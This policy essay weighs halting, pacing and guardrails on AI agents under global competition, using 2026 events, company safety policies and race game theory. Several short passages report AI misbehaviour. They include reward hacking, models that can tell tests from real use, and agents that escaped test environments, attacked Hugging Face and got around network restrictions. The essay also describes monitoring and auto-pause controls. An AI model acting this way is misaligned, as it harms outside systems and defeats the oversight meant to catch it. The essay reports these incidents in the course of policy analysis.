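# Halting Frontier AI or Putting Guardrails on AI Agents: Which Can Work Under Global Competition?

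## What is being proposed: a halt, a slower pace, or guardrails on agents?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building more capable ones. A few companies do most of that work: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX's AI arm in the United States, and several laboratories in China. In 2026, the leaders of four of the American companies, more than a thousand industry employees and a few legislators called for slowing the work, creating the means to slow it, or stopping it. Opponents replied that whoever stops will lose to someone who doesn't, and some would rather limit what AI systems may do. The debate is hard for outsiders to follow because people use "pause", "pace" and "guardrails" almost interchangeably for measures that apply at different stages of a model's life.

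### How a model is made, and when it becomes an agent

Training and running AI models requires compute, which means chips, data centres and electricity. A model is a network of simple processing units, and the strengths of the connections between them, called weights, are numbers. In the first long stage of training, the developer feeds the network an enormous quantity of text, code and images. Each time the network predicts wrongly, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that its next prediction is slightly better. Nobody writes down the resulting rules, so the developer can't look up what the model will do.

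Post-training then turns this predictor into something useful. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task repeatedly and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. Fortune (2026) described the method's known weakness, "reward hacking," where the model earns the reward in a way its trainers never intended, such as by cheating on an assessment.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, says that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. It attributes recent gains increasingly to post-training and to extra compute when systems are used, rather than to sheer size. A halt based only on the size of the initial training run would therefore miss much of the improvement.

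Before release, the developer tests the model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. The same experts warn that these test results do not reliably predict what happens in real use, and that models have become better at telling tests from real use. The developer's own staff also often use the model before customers do. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude, the company's model, had written more than 80% of the code being added to Anthropic's codebase in May. If AI systems continue to take over the work of building their successors, the field calls the result recursive self-improvement. A model can therefore change the course of development before the public has heard of it, and a rule that takes effect only at release comes too late to prevent that.

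An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions. If a traveller asks a chatbot for the cheapest train to Edinburgh on Friday, it suggests one. An agent built on the same model gets a browser, the traveller's card details and an instruction to buy the ticket. It searches, compares fares, fills in the form and pays. If the site rejects the card, the agent tries something else, which might be a second card saved in the browser, one issued by the traveller's employer.

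The technical difference is small. A program around the model carries out each action the model proposes, feeds back the result and prompts it for the next one. But errors now have consequences in the world, and each step can begin without a person checking the one before. The report's experts rate agents as the greater risk because people have less chance to intervene before a failure does harm.

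### Three proposals

A **halt** stops the development of more capable frontier models, though existing models may stay in use. A halt meant to be temporary is a pause, and a pause imposed by law or formal agreement is a moratorium. The main example before the US Congress is the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar outlined in a summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The bill would stop advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place.

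**Pacing** limits the rate at which frontier models improve. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and wants outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so, starting with evaluators who work inside each company. In practice, pacing can resemble a halt, since a company must wait if its evaluators are not satisfied. But work continues under pacing unless someone finds a reason to delay it, whereas a halt lasts until someone finds a reason to resume.

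**Guardrails** limit what agents may do and impose duties on those who build and use them, but allow capability development to continue. For the agent buying a train ticket, they might be a spending cap, a list of permitted websites and a requirement that the traveller confirm any payment. Fortune reported that OpenAI had built monitoring tools that alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity by a model, and trigger an automatic pause if the teams can't resolve the alert in that time. This pause interrupts the activity that set off the alert, but work on the next model can continue.

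| | What stops | Who must comply | What triggers it | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Halt** | Development of more capable models | Every frontier developer the law or agreement covers | A law taking effect, or a danger sign agreed in advance | A national regulator; across borders, inspectors whom governments have yet to appoint |
| **Pacing** | Nothing outright; improvement slows | Frontier companies, singly or together | Capabilities outrunning safety work | Outside evaluators; governments, if the limits are to bind |
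| **Guardrails** | Particular actions by agents | Those who build agents and those who use them | A forbidden action or a monitoring alert | The developer or user; regulators and courts where the law sets duties |

### The calls from 2023 to 2026

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories called on all laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and verifiably, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that other AI research, and products already on the market, could continue. Nearly 32,000 people signed the letter, but it "was not heeded", as the institute wrote three years later in *Anthropic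 warns of AI self-improvement risks, considers a pause* (2026).

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that significantly outperforms humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Unlike the institute's previous attempt, it set no fixed period and named no model. The prohibition would end only once scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supported going ahead, but the statement did not specify who would judge either condition. The early signatories were an unusual mix. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed both men alongside Steve Bannon. The institute's website later showed more than 134,000 signatures.

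Most of the calls of 2026 came from inside the industry, and they asked for less than the headlines suggested. In their June paper for Anthropic, Favaro and Clark wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Anthropic expected to use that option itself if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. According to the paper, a credible pause would require several well-funded laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, with terms setting out what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. AFP headlined Pigman's story *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development*, although the paper asked only for the ability to pause. The story also quoted Clark telling the BBC that the industry had a gas pedal but no brake pedal.

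ControlAI, a group campaigning for an international ban on superintelligence, immediately pointed out the difference in *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*. It quoted Clark telling CNN, "We're going to keep building it," when asked whether the industry should slow down. It found the same hedging in a post by OpenAI's Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, who wanted an international organisation able to slow frontier development "when needed". ControlAI is right about the wording, which commits neither company to anything. It also accused both companies of deliberately playing to two audiences, but the wording can't establish their motives.

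In late July 2026, employees of the frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Society "may need the option to buy time", but every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing the whole frontier do not exist. The employees therefore ask only that the US government support international work on the technical methods and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier" once AI systems automate their own development.

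By 19 September the statement had 1,386 signatories, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki, and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. They are a small and rather senior minority. Shortly after publication, about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed, according to a count based on LinkedIn staff numbers and quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. SpaceX was conspicuously missing.

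Mowshowitz, a commentator who supports the statement, stressed that it calls for preparation and not for slowing down now. He thought this made so many signatures possible, because people could sign without agreeing that it was time to slow down. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, called the statement "softpedaling". He wanted it to ask for "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz also preferred that version, but thought many people would not have signed it if it had included the word "stop".

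Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis went further on Saturday 12 September, after a summer in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. Amodei published the essay on pacing at 10 a.m. Eastern time, and Berkowitz (2026) recorded the replies in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Musk, who runs SpaceX and had stayed out of earlier industry calls, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour later. Altman agreed at 12:30 that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Hassabis, of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct and the details needed working through. The four were now calling for an actual slowdown, not only for the means to slow down. They did not call for a halt, and Berkowitz pointed out that they had yet to agree on what "slow" meant.

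Sanders wants a compulsory halt. In March 2026, the senator and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a bill to stop the construction of new data centres, as PC Gamer reported in *Senator Bernie Sanders announces bill to pause US data center construction*. On 3 September, Sanders became the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). On 23 September, Sanders and Casar unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced development, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and the "corporate death penalty" for companies. The announcement by Sanders's Senate office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, presented the bill as a way to hold Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic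 to promises each had made at some point to stop or pause if their models outgrew their safeguards.

Once the pause ended, developers would have to file plans with the new agency before starting work and get its approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, but how many it would pause is less clear. The summary defines superintelligence to include any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and a strict regulator could well apply that definition to models already on sale.

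Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind were among the bill's supporters, according to *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. The report gave the bill little chance of passing in Congress, which Republicans then controlled. The bill would also direct the US government to seek international agreements against superintelligence, but the American pause would take effect whether or not any were reached. Casar acknowledged to reporters that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to pausing without such agreements.

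### The two claims in dispute

Their objection is the first of two claims that decide whether a halt makes sense. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put it bluntly in early September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The claim is that if the leader stops, its rivals will catch up and pass it, so the leader will lose its position and nobody will be safer.

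Favaro and Clark concede much of this for unilateral restraint, where one company or country halts or slows down while its rivals carry on. They wrote that a pause by one laboratory would change who is in the lead and accomplish little else. They disagree with Bessent about coordinated restraint, where rivals halt or slow down together on agreed terms. In his remark, Bessent rules that out by assuming that China would never take part.

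The other claim is that guardrails on agents are a better alternative to a halt. They apply where an agent does its damage, and every company can keep improving its models, so in principle no company has to fall behind by adopting them. For this claim to hold, guardrails have to stay in use in a market where a less restricted agent may get more done for its owner. They also have to cover the dangers that made people ask for a halt, some of which arise during training and internal use, before any customer has an agent.

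## Why is stopping alone expected to fail?

Suppose one company stops improving its models while its competitors continue. A rival soon sells a better model, and customers who build on the best one available switch to it. Investors who valued the company for its growth sell their shares, which leaves it less money for compute, and researchers who want to work at the frontier leave for its competitors. The company loses income and influence over how AI develops, but the risk remains because a rival builds the system anyway, perhaps with less care.

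The financial steps are plausible. Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, wrote in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that Anthropic and OpenAI appear to see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, where neither will slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. He added that both were preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and that AI stocks fell after their chief executives endorsed pacing. OpenAI was already under pressure. Its revenue reached $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, but its operating loss widened to $12.3 billion, while Anthropic took in more than $11.5 billion, according to figures collected by Liu Xiaojie (2026) in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*.

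The part of the argument about losing staff is weaker. When OpenAI paused some of its work in August, Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that even more of its researchers would have left if it hadn't. A company can also lose talent by racing if its employees fear what they are building.

For a country, the expected loss is military and economic. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), predicted that superintelligence would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade and might raise economic growth to tens of percent a year. If so, a country that stopped could neither deter nor outproduce a rival that continued. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts a version of this argument. In a passage quoted by Berkowitz,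 he wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's, because beyond that point Chinese projects "will pull ahead".

The companies have also promoted this story. Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, attended Donald Trump's inauguration and the next day ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argued that the story benefits the people who tell it. That is a good reason to examine the argument closely, though it could still be correct.

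### A two-player example

Companies A and B each decide once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to pause or race. The table gives invented payoffs, A's first.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. Racing is better for A either way, and B's position is the same, so both race and get 1 each, when pausing together would have given them 3 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma Martin had in mind. A promise from B to pause doesn't help, because A does best by racing while B keeps its promise.

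These payoffs assume that the winner keeps its gains. Suppose instead that a company racing alone has a chance d of causing a catastrophe that leaves it with nothing. Racing alone is then worth 4(1 − d). At d = 25%, this equals 3, the value of a joint pause. At any higher d, it is worth less, so A no longer has a reason to race if its partner pauses.

A may still fear that B will race. Take d = 50%, so that racing alone is worth 2, and let p be A's estimate of the probability that B will pause. Pausing is worth 3p to A, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so pausing is better when p is above one half. In general, pausing is better for A when p is above 1/(4d). At d = 30%, A has to be 83% sure that B will pause, and even at d = 100% it has to be 25% sure. Two companies that both dread the outcome can therefore still race because each expects the other to.

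The example leaves out a lot. Both players choose once and at the same time, whereas real companies watch each other and adjust. The players can only pause or race, so the example excludes pacing. They also agree on d, which real companies don't. Finally, the example has only two players. If A faced four rivals and thought each had an independent 84% chance of pausing, it would see only about a 50% chance that all four would pause.

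The example's most important simplification is that the catastrophe lowers only the payoff of a company that wins alone. A company that paused gets 0 whether the winner succeeds or destroys them both, but a disaster on the scale people fear would hit everyone. Suppose, then, that a catastrophe takes a further 10 points from each player and has a 50% chance of happening whenever anyone races, so each player's expected loss is 5. If B races, A now gets −5 by pausing and −4 by racing. Racing remains one point better however bad the catastrophe is, because A faces the same expected loss either way. If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and −3 by racing. The confidence A needs that B will pause drops from one half to one seventh. A worse catastrophe therefore makes a joint pause much easier to sustain, but it does not deter a player who is certain that the other will race.

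*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reached a bleaker result for races in which the winner gains a large advantage. In its model, players deploy early, as if there were no risk, however large the catastrophe. The risk of a severe, irreversible mistake is normally a reason to wait, but the prospect of coming second removes too much of the value of waiting.

### More teams, and better-informed teams, make a race riskier

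Real companies also choose how carefully to race. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents the literature's standard model of this choice. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it, each team has a capability c, which is how quickly it could build transformative AI without precautions. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its system avoids disaster if it wins. Precautions take time, so a team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. If a disaster happens, every team gets nothing.

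Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.7 and the follower 0.4, both know this, and both care only about winning. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, its score (capability minus safety) is 0.2, and the follower can beat it by choosing a safety level just below 0.2. The leader is secure only if it lowers its own safety to 0.3, because then the follower can't win even with no precautions. At that level, the chance of disaster is 70%. The leader's safety level equals its lead, so competition would drive safety to zero if the two were equally capable.

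Adding teams raises the risk of disaster because the capability gap between the best and second-best teams tends to shrink. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and only winning counts, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two fully informed teams and 83% with five.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were surprised to find that the chance of disaster is lower when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, at 50% for two teams and 80% for five. A team without this information knows that a small cut in safety will probably not change who wins, so the cut is less tempting. A leader who can see a rival just behind knows which precautions it would have to drop to stay ahead. Rivals who agree to a pause would therefore want to know whether the others have stopped, but might be safer not knowing how close the others' capabilities are to their own.

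Teams in the model can also differ in how much they mind losing. The less they mind, the safer the race, since a team content to see a careful rival win has little reason to cut corners. The model is deliberately crude. It covers a single race and assumes that every precaution slows a team by a fixed amount. But it explains why some people who take AI risk very seriously oppose a unilateral pause.

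Shulman wrote in a comment on Nate Sharpe's *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (2025) that an American slowdown without a binding agreement would narrow the gap with China and leave "less slack" for alignment, or making AI systems behave as intended. It would also leave less room to pause later, when a pause would matter more. Shulman compared such a slowdown to NATO destroying all its nuclear weapons at once, which a supporter of arms reduction treaties could reasonably oppose.

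The commenter Larks gave three ways this could be wrong. The country that keeps going might gain such a large lead that it has more slack than anyone had before. It might pause too, because it no longer has anyone to race. Or it might slow down because it had been copying the leader's models and smuggling the leader's chips. Shulman thought the first two were unlikely. He accepted part of the third, but still expected the gap to close, with most of the slowdown coming early, when it matters least. Their disagreement over the third depends largely on how much followers rely on the leader, and evidence on catch-up times can help settle that.

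### Is there anything to win?

The argument so far is that whoever pauses alone loses the race, but some writers question whether the race is worth winning. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) examine the view that a country, usually the United States, should prioritize speed to be the first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of work. On this view, a country should avoid rules that slow its own developers and should try to slow its competitors. The two writers argue that racing is against a country's own interests because it raises the chance of catastrophe, including nuclear instability, and leaves too little time for safety research. Winning may also bring less than supporters of racing expect, because a lead in AI need not allow the winner to dominate the losers.

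Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued in *The Manhattan Trap* that the premise behind the race is itself a reason not to race. If superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, a rival about to lose has strong reason to attack before the leader finishes. Each side also has reason to put speed ahead of control. If one side wins and keeps control, the system concentrates so much power that it threatens the winner's own democracy. Katzke and Futerman concluded that countries face a problem of trust rather than a prisoner's dilemma, the same change that a high d produces in the two-player example. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also argued that self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium.

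Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, Axios reported. That isn't quite the same quantity as d, but it gives a sense of scale. In the simple version of the example, a d of 10% is too low to matter, because racing alone is still worth 3.6. If catastrophe lowers everyone's payoff by a further 10, racing alone is worth 2.6 and a joint pause is better. So people who agree on the probability can still disagree about whether the race is worth winning, depending on how much worse they think extinction is than losing to a rival.

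These replies are persuasive against racing as a national goal. They are a much weaker case for a company or country to stop alone, since it would still be exposed to whatever its rival builds. They support coordinated restraint by showing that both sides could want it.

Matthew Barnett, another commenter on Sharpe's essay, denied that there is a coordination problem. He argued that human extinction would kill the engineers and investors responsible along with everyone else, and that the benefits of AI, such as higher incomes and earlier cures, would also reach almost everyone. Each company therefore weighs most of the harms and benefits that society would. If some companies go fast and others want to slow down, he argued, it is because they disagree about the facts.

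Disagreement about the facts surely explains part of it. But the profits, share price and influence that come from leading are not widely shared. Barnett's account also implies that a company that believes the risk is high will slow down whatever its rivals do. The conduct of OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 is a partial test of this.

### What OpenAI stopped, and what it cost

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused research runs that let a frontier model run code or use tools that reached the internet. It then restored a restricted way to run code and reviewed the affected work item by item. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that on 7 August OpenAI announced it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its forthcoming model Astra, and would slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place.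 Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that this may have been the first public case of a frontier company slowing a model specifically because of its hacking abilities.

OpenAI disclosed a bigger stop on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many research jobs that did not yet meet its new security rules. Smaller training runs and some of the work on Astra continued.

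OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no sum. The only figure it published was for the new monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much compute as the model activity being monitored and will continue after the pause ends. According to Liu, Altman said that new models would still come soon and that the delay would affect later releases. Liu also reported a suspicion circulating online that a company might cite safety to cover for a training run that had gone badly. Outsiders can't easily tell such a pause from one made for safety.

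On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* identified Astra as the company's first model to reach its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, 16 days after announcing the pause.

The next stop came that same month, after an agent got around the network restrictions of its test environment on 20 September. OpenAI suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its newest models, while ChatGPT and the service for outside developers ran as normal, the newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI also decided to abandon the training run involved and start a new one, so some work was lost, not just delayed. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to a statement quoted in KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, and it expected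 to have to pause again.

The suspension lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). That count starts with the incident, five days before OpenAI announced the pause. The public learned of the restart only on 23 October, when OpenAI said it had tightened security and barred internet access during frontier training, as KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported. For those three weeks, competitors deciding whether to slow down as well would not have known that OpenAI had resumed training.

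Anthropic stopped some work too. In mid-August it said its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. About two weeks later it revealed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

So companies can stop alone, at least for a few weeks, without the collapse that the argument predicts. But these episodes provide little evidence about a six-month halt, because customers never lost a product, the two strongest competitors slowed down at around the same time, and each decided for itself when to restart. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down."

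### How company policies treat a pause when rivals continue

Companies had addressed this problem in writing well before 2026. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks.

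The company could back out of the pledge, though many readers took it as unconditional. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account from inside Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions specifically warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones.

Anthropic eased its safety restrictions in February 2026, with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told *TIME* it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force from 8 July, argues that if one developer pauses while others press on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections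 would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy adds that this situation "has not yet arisen".

The policy now has two tiers. One contains what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors, such as publishing regular risk reports and keeping comprehensive logs of its internal AI development. The other contains recommendations that it thinks the whole industry would have to follow to keep catastrophic risk low, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In an appendix on competitors, it commits to staying in line with those recommendations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. A player in the two-player example would follow the same rule at a high d, pausing only when sufficiently sure that the other will pause. The rule doesn't specify how Anthropic would become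 confident, and a rival with the same policy could wait for Anthropic to go first.

OpenAI's requirements, by contrast, apply by default, but the company announced in April 2025 that it might adjust them if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that the risk landscape had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". The clause doesn't mention pausing, and it would not apply if a rival trained a more powerful model in private without releasing it.

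OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also requires safeguards during development, regardless of release plans, once a model reaches the Critical level. That provision slowed Astra in August even though OpenAI's competitors had not stopped, which suggests that company policies can constrain development under competition. In May 2026, OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By 18 August, the company was rewriting it, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A company that writes its own policy can loosen it under commercial pressure as easily as it can tighten it after an accident.

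### After the endorsements

By mid-September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind had all endorsed pacing, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Yet customers would have seen no slowdown over the next two months. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. It scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and broke the record of 169 held by GPT-6 Astra, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November. By 17 November, Epoch AI, which runs the index, rated OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with Claude Fable 5.2. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon the next day, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

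The index had been rising by about 14 points a year. It then gained five points in roughly two months after Astra's release, about twice that rate, though two scores are weak evidence of a trend. On 10 November, Musk predicted that SpaceX's Grok 5 would overtake Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 within two or three months, according to the *International Business Times UK*.

Releases are an imperfect measure of pacing. A model released in October may have finished most of its training before September, and all four companies might have moved faster without their new caution. Amodei had warned that progress under pacing would "still seem fast". But the September endorsements included no rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies are keeping to what they endorsed.

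David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, had anticipated this. On the night of the endorsements, he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government to act. If they didn't, he wrote in a post quoted by Berkowitz, their appeals would prove to be "just another bid for regulatory capture" or election-season manipulation. Regulatory capture here means persuading the government to write rules that shut out smaller competitors.

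Altman came closest to accepting the challenge. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman said OpenAI would welcome a federal framework but did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. The pause later that month fits that answer, although an accident prompted it. In the essay that morning, Amodei had already committed Anthropic to act alone on one point, giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and Altman promised that OpenAI would follow. Limits on the rate of progress belong to the second step of Amodei's plan, which requires coordination across the industry and, for some measures, government support because of legal obstacles. Neither company offered to go slower than its rivals by a stated amount.

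This doesn't prove Sacks's accusation. Sacks was among those arguing that slowing down lets adversaries catch up. If that is right, even a sincere company would refuse to slow down alone, so refusing the challenge doesn't show whether a company is bluffing or constrained by competition.

Lobbying is better evidence, since a company that keeps going only because its rivals do should want a rule that binds them all. Axios reported that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI told Axios that it was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require, including a formal policy for reporting serious incidents. A company may have good reasons to object to a particular audit bill, but fear of falling behind is a poor one if the bill would bind its American rivals too.

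## How long could a leader stand still before being overtaken?

People who say "we would fall behind" rarely say how soon. A leader whose rivals need three years to catch up would lose little of its lead in a six-month halt, but if they need only two weeks, OpenAI nearly lost its lead during its 11-day suspension in September. The answer depends on how far behind the rivals are now, which researchers can roughly measure, and on how fast they would move once the leader stopped, which researchers have to model.

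### How far behind is China?

Most published figures compare closed models with open-weight ones, whose developers let anyone download the weights. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the comparison also estimates China's lag. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports how much earlier a publicly available closed model first reached the scores of the leading open models on an Artificial Analysis index. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a score of 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

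These figures depend on when the gap is measured, which is smaller just after a Chinese release than just before one. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the lag then grew by a day every day because no better open model appeared.

Other tests mostly give longer gaps. Epoch AI found in May that open models had trailed by an average of four months since January on its broad index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lag at 4.4 months, measured by the length of task a model can complete. On cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported in October that the top open model, GLM-5.3 from China's Zhipu AI, matched the scores of the closed frontier six to seven months before. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute had tested two earlier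 Chinese models and found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

The best recent figures for China's lag are about three months on general ability and six or seven on hacking. The true lag would be shorter if a Chinese company had a stronger closed model, and longer if American companies had stronger models withheld from the public. At least one such American model is known. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, compared GLM-5.3's ability to build complete cyberattacks with that of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier but released only to selected defenders. Raschka's method counts only publicly available models, so it would leave out Mythos Preview.

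The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can tune a model to a public test, and its questions can leak into training data by accident. Old tests also become so easy that they no longer distinguish the best models, so SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows chips and AI, compared models on a different set of tests for each period.

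Even with a perfect test, the bigger problem would be that the lag measures how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, not how long the follower would need to reach the leader's current position with its own ideas and chips. A company that learns quickly from the leader's models could stay three months behind for years, yet need a year to do the leader's last three months of work by itself.

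### What happens when the leader stops

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, separates the two sources of a follower's progress. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, puts capability on a scale where 0 is an AI that automates machine learning engineering and 1 is an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each month, the follower advances by

*own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)*

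The second term is diffusion, the spread of the leader's methods and results to its followers. Diffusion closes a fixed share δ of the gap every month, and in Gan's main example δ is 0.106.

The leader starts at 0 and the follower, six months behind, starts at −0.058. Each month, the follower gains 0.106 × 0.058, or about 0.0062, through diffusion from the leader and about 0.0014 from its own research. The total is about 0.0076 a month, of which some 81% comes from the leader.

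The follower draws level with a halted leader in month 12. At that speed it would take under eight months, but the monthly gain from diffusion is a share of the remaining gap, so it shrinks as the gap closes. After six months, the gap is about 0.023 and diffusion adds 0.0024 a month. By then the follower's own research has risen to about 0.0022 a month, because its compute keeps growing and its improving models help with the research. In month 12, diffusion reaches zero and own research adds 0.0032. If own research had stayed at its starting speed, the follower would have needed about 16 months.

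A follower with as much compute as the leader needs only 4.4 months to catch up, although it also starts six months behind and Gan assumes it gains nothing from diffusion. It has to repeat six months of the leader's past work, but it can use today's compute. In the model, compute doubles every six months, and doubling the speed of research takes four times the compute. The follower's research therefore runs about 41% faster than the leader's did at the start of those six months.

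Gan's other cases fall in between. In all of them, the follower is six months behind when the leader halts.

| Follower's own research speed, relative to the leader's | Share of initial progress from diffusion | Months to catch a halted leader |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 81% | 12.0 |
| 0.27 | 61% | 9.1 |
| 0.42 | 41% | 7.6 |
| 0.71 | none | 6.0 |
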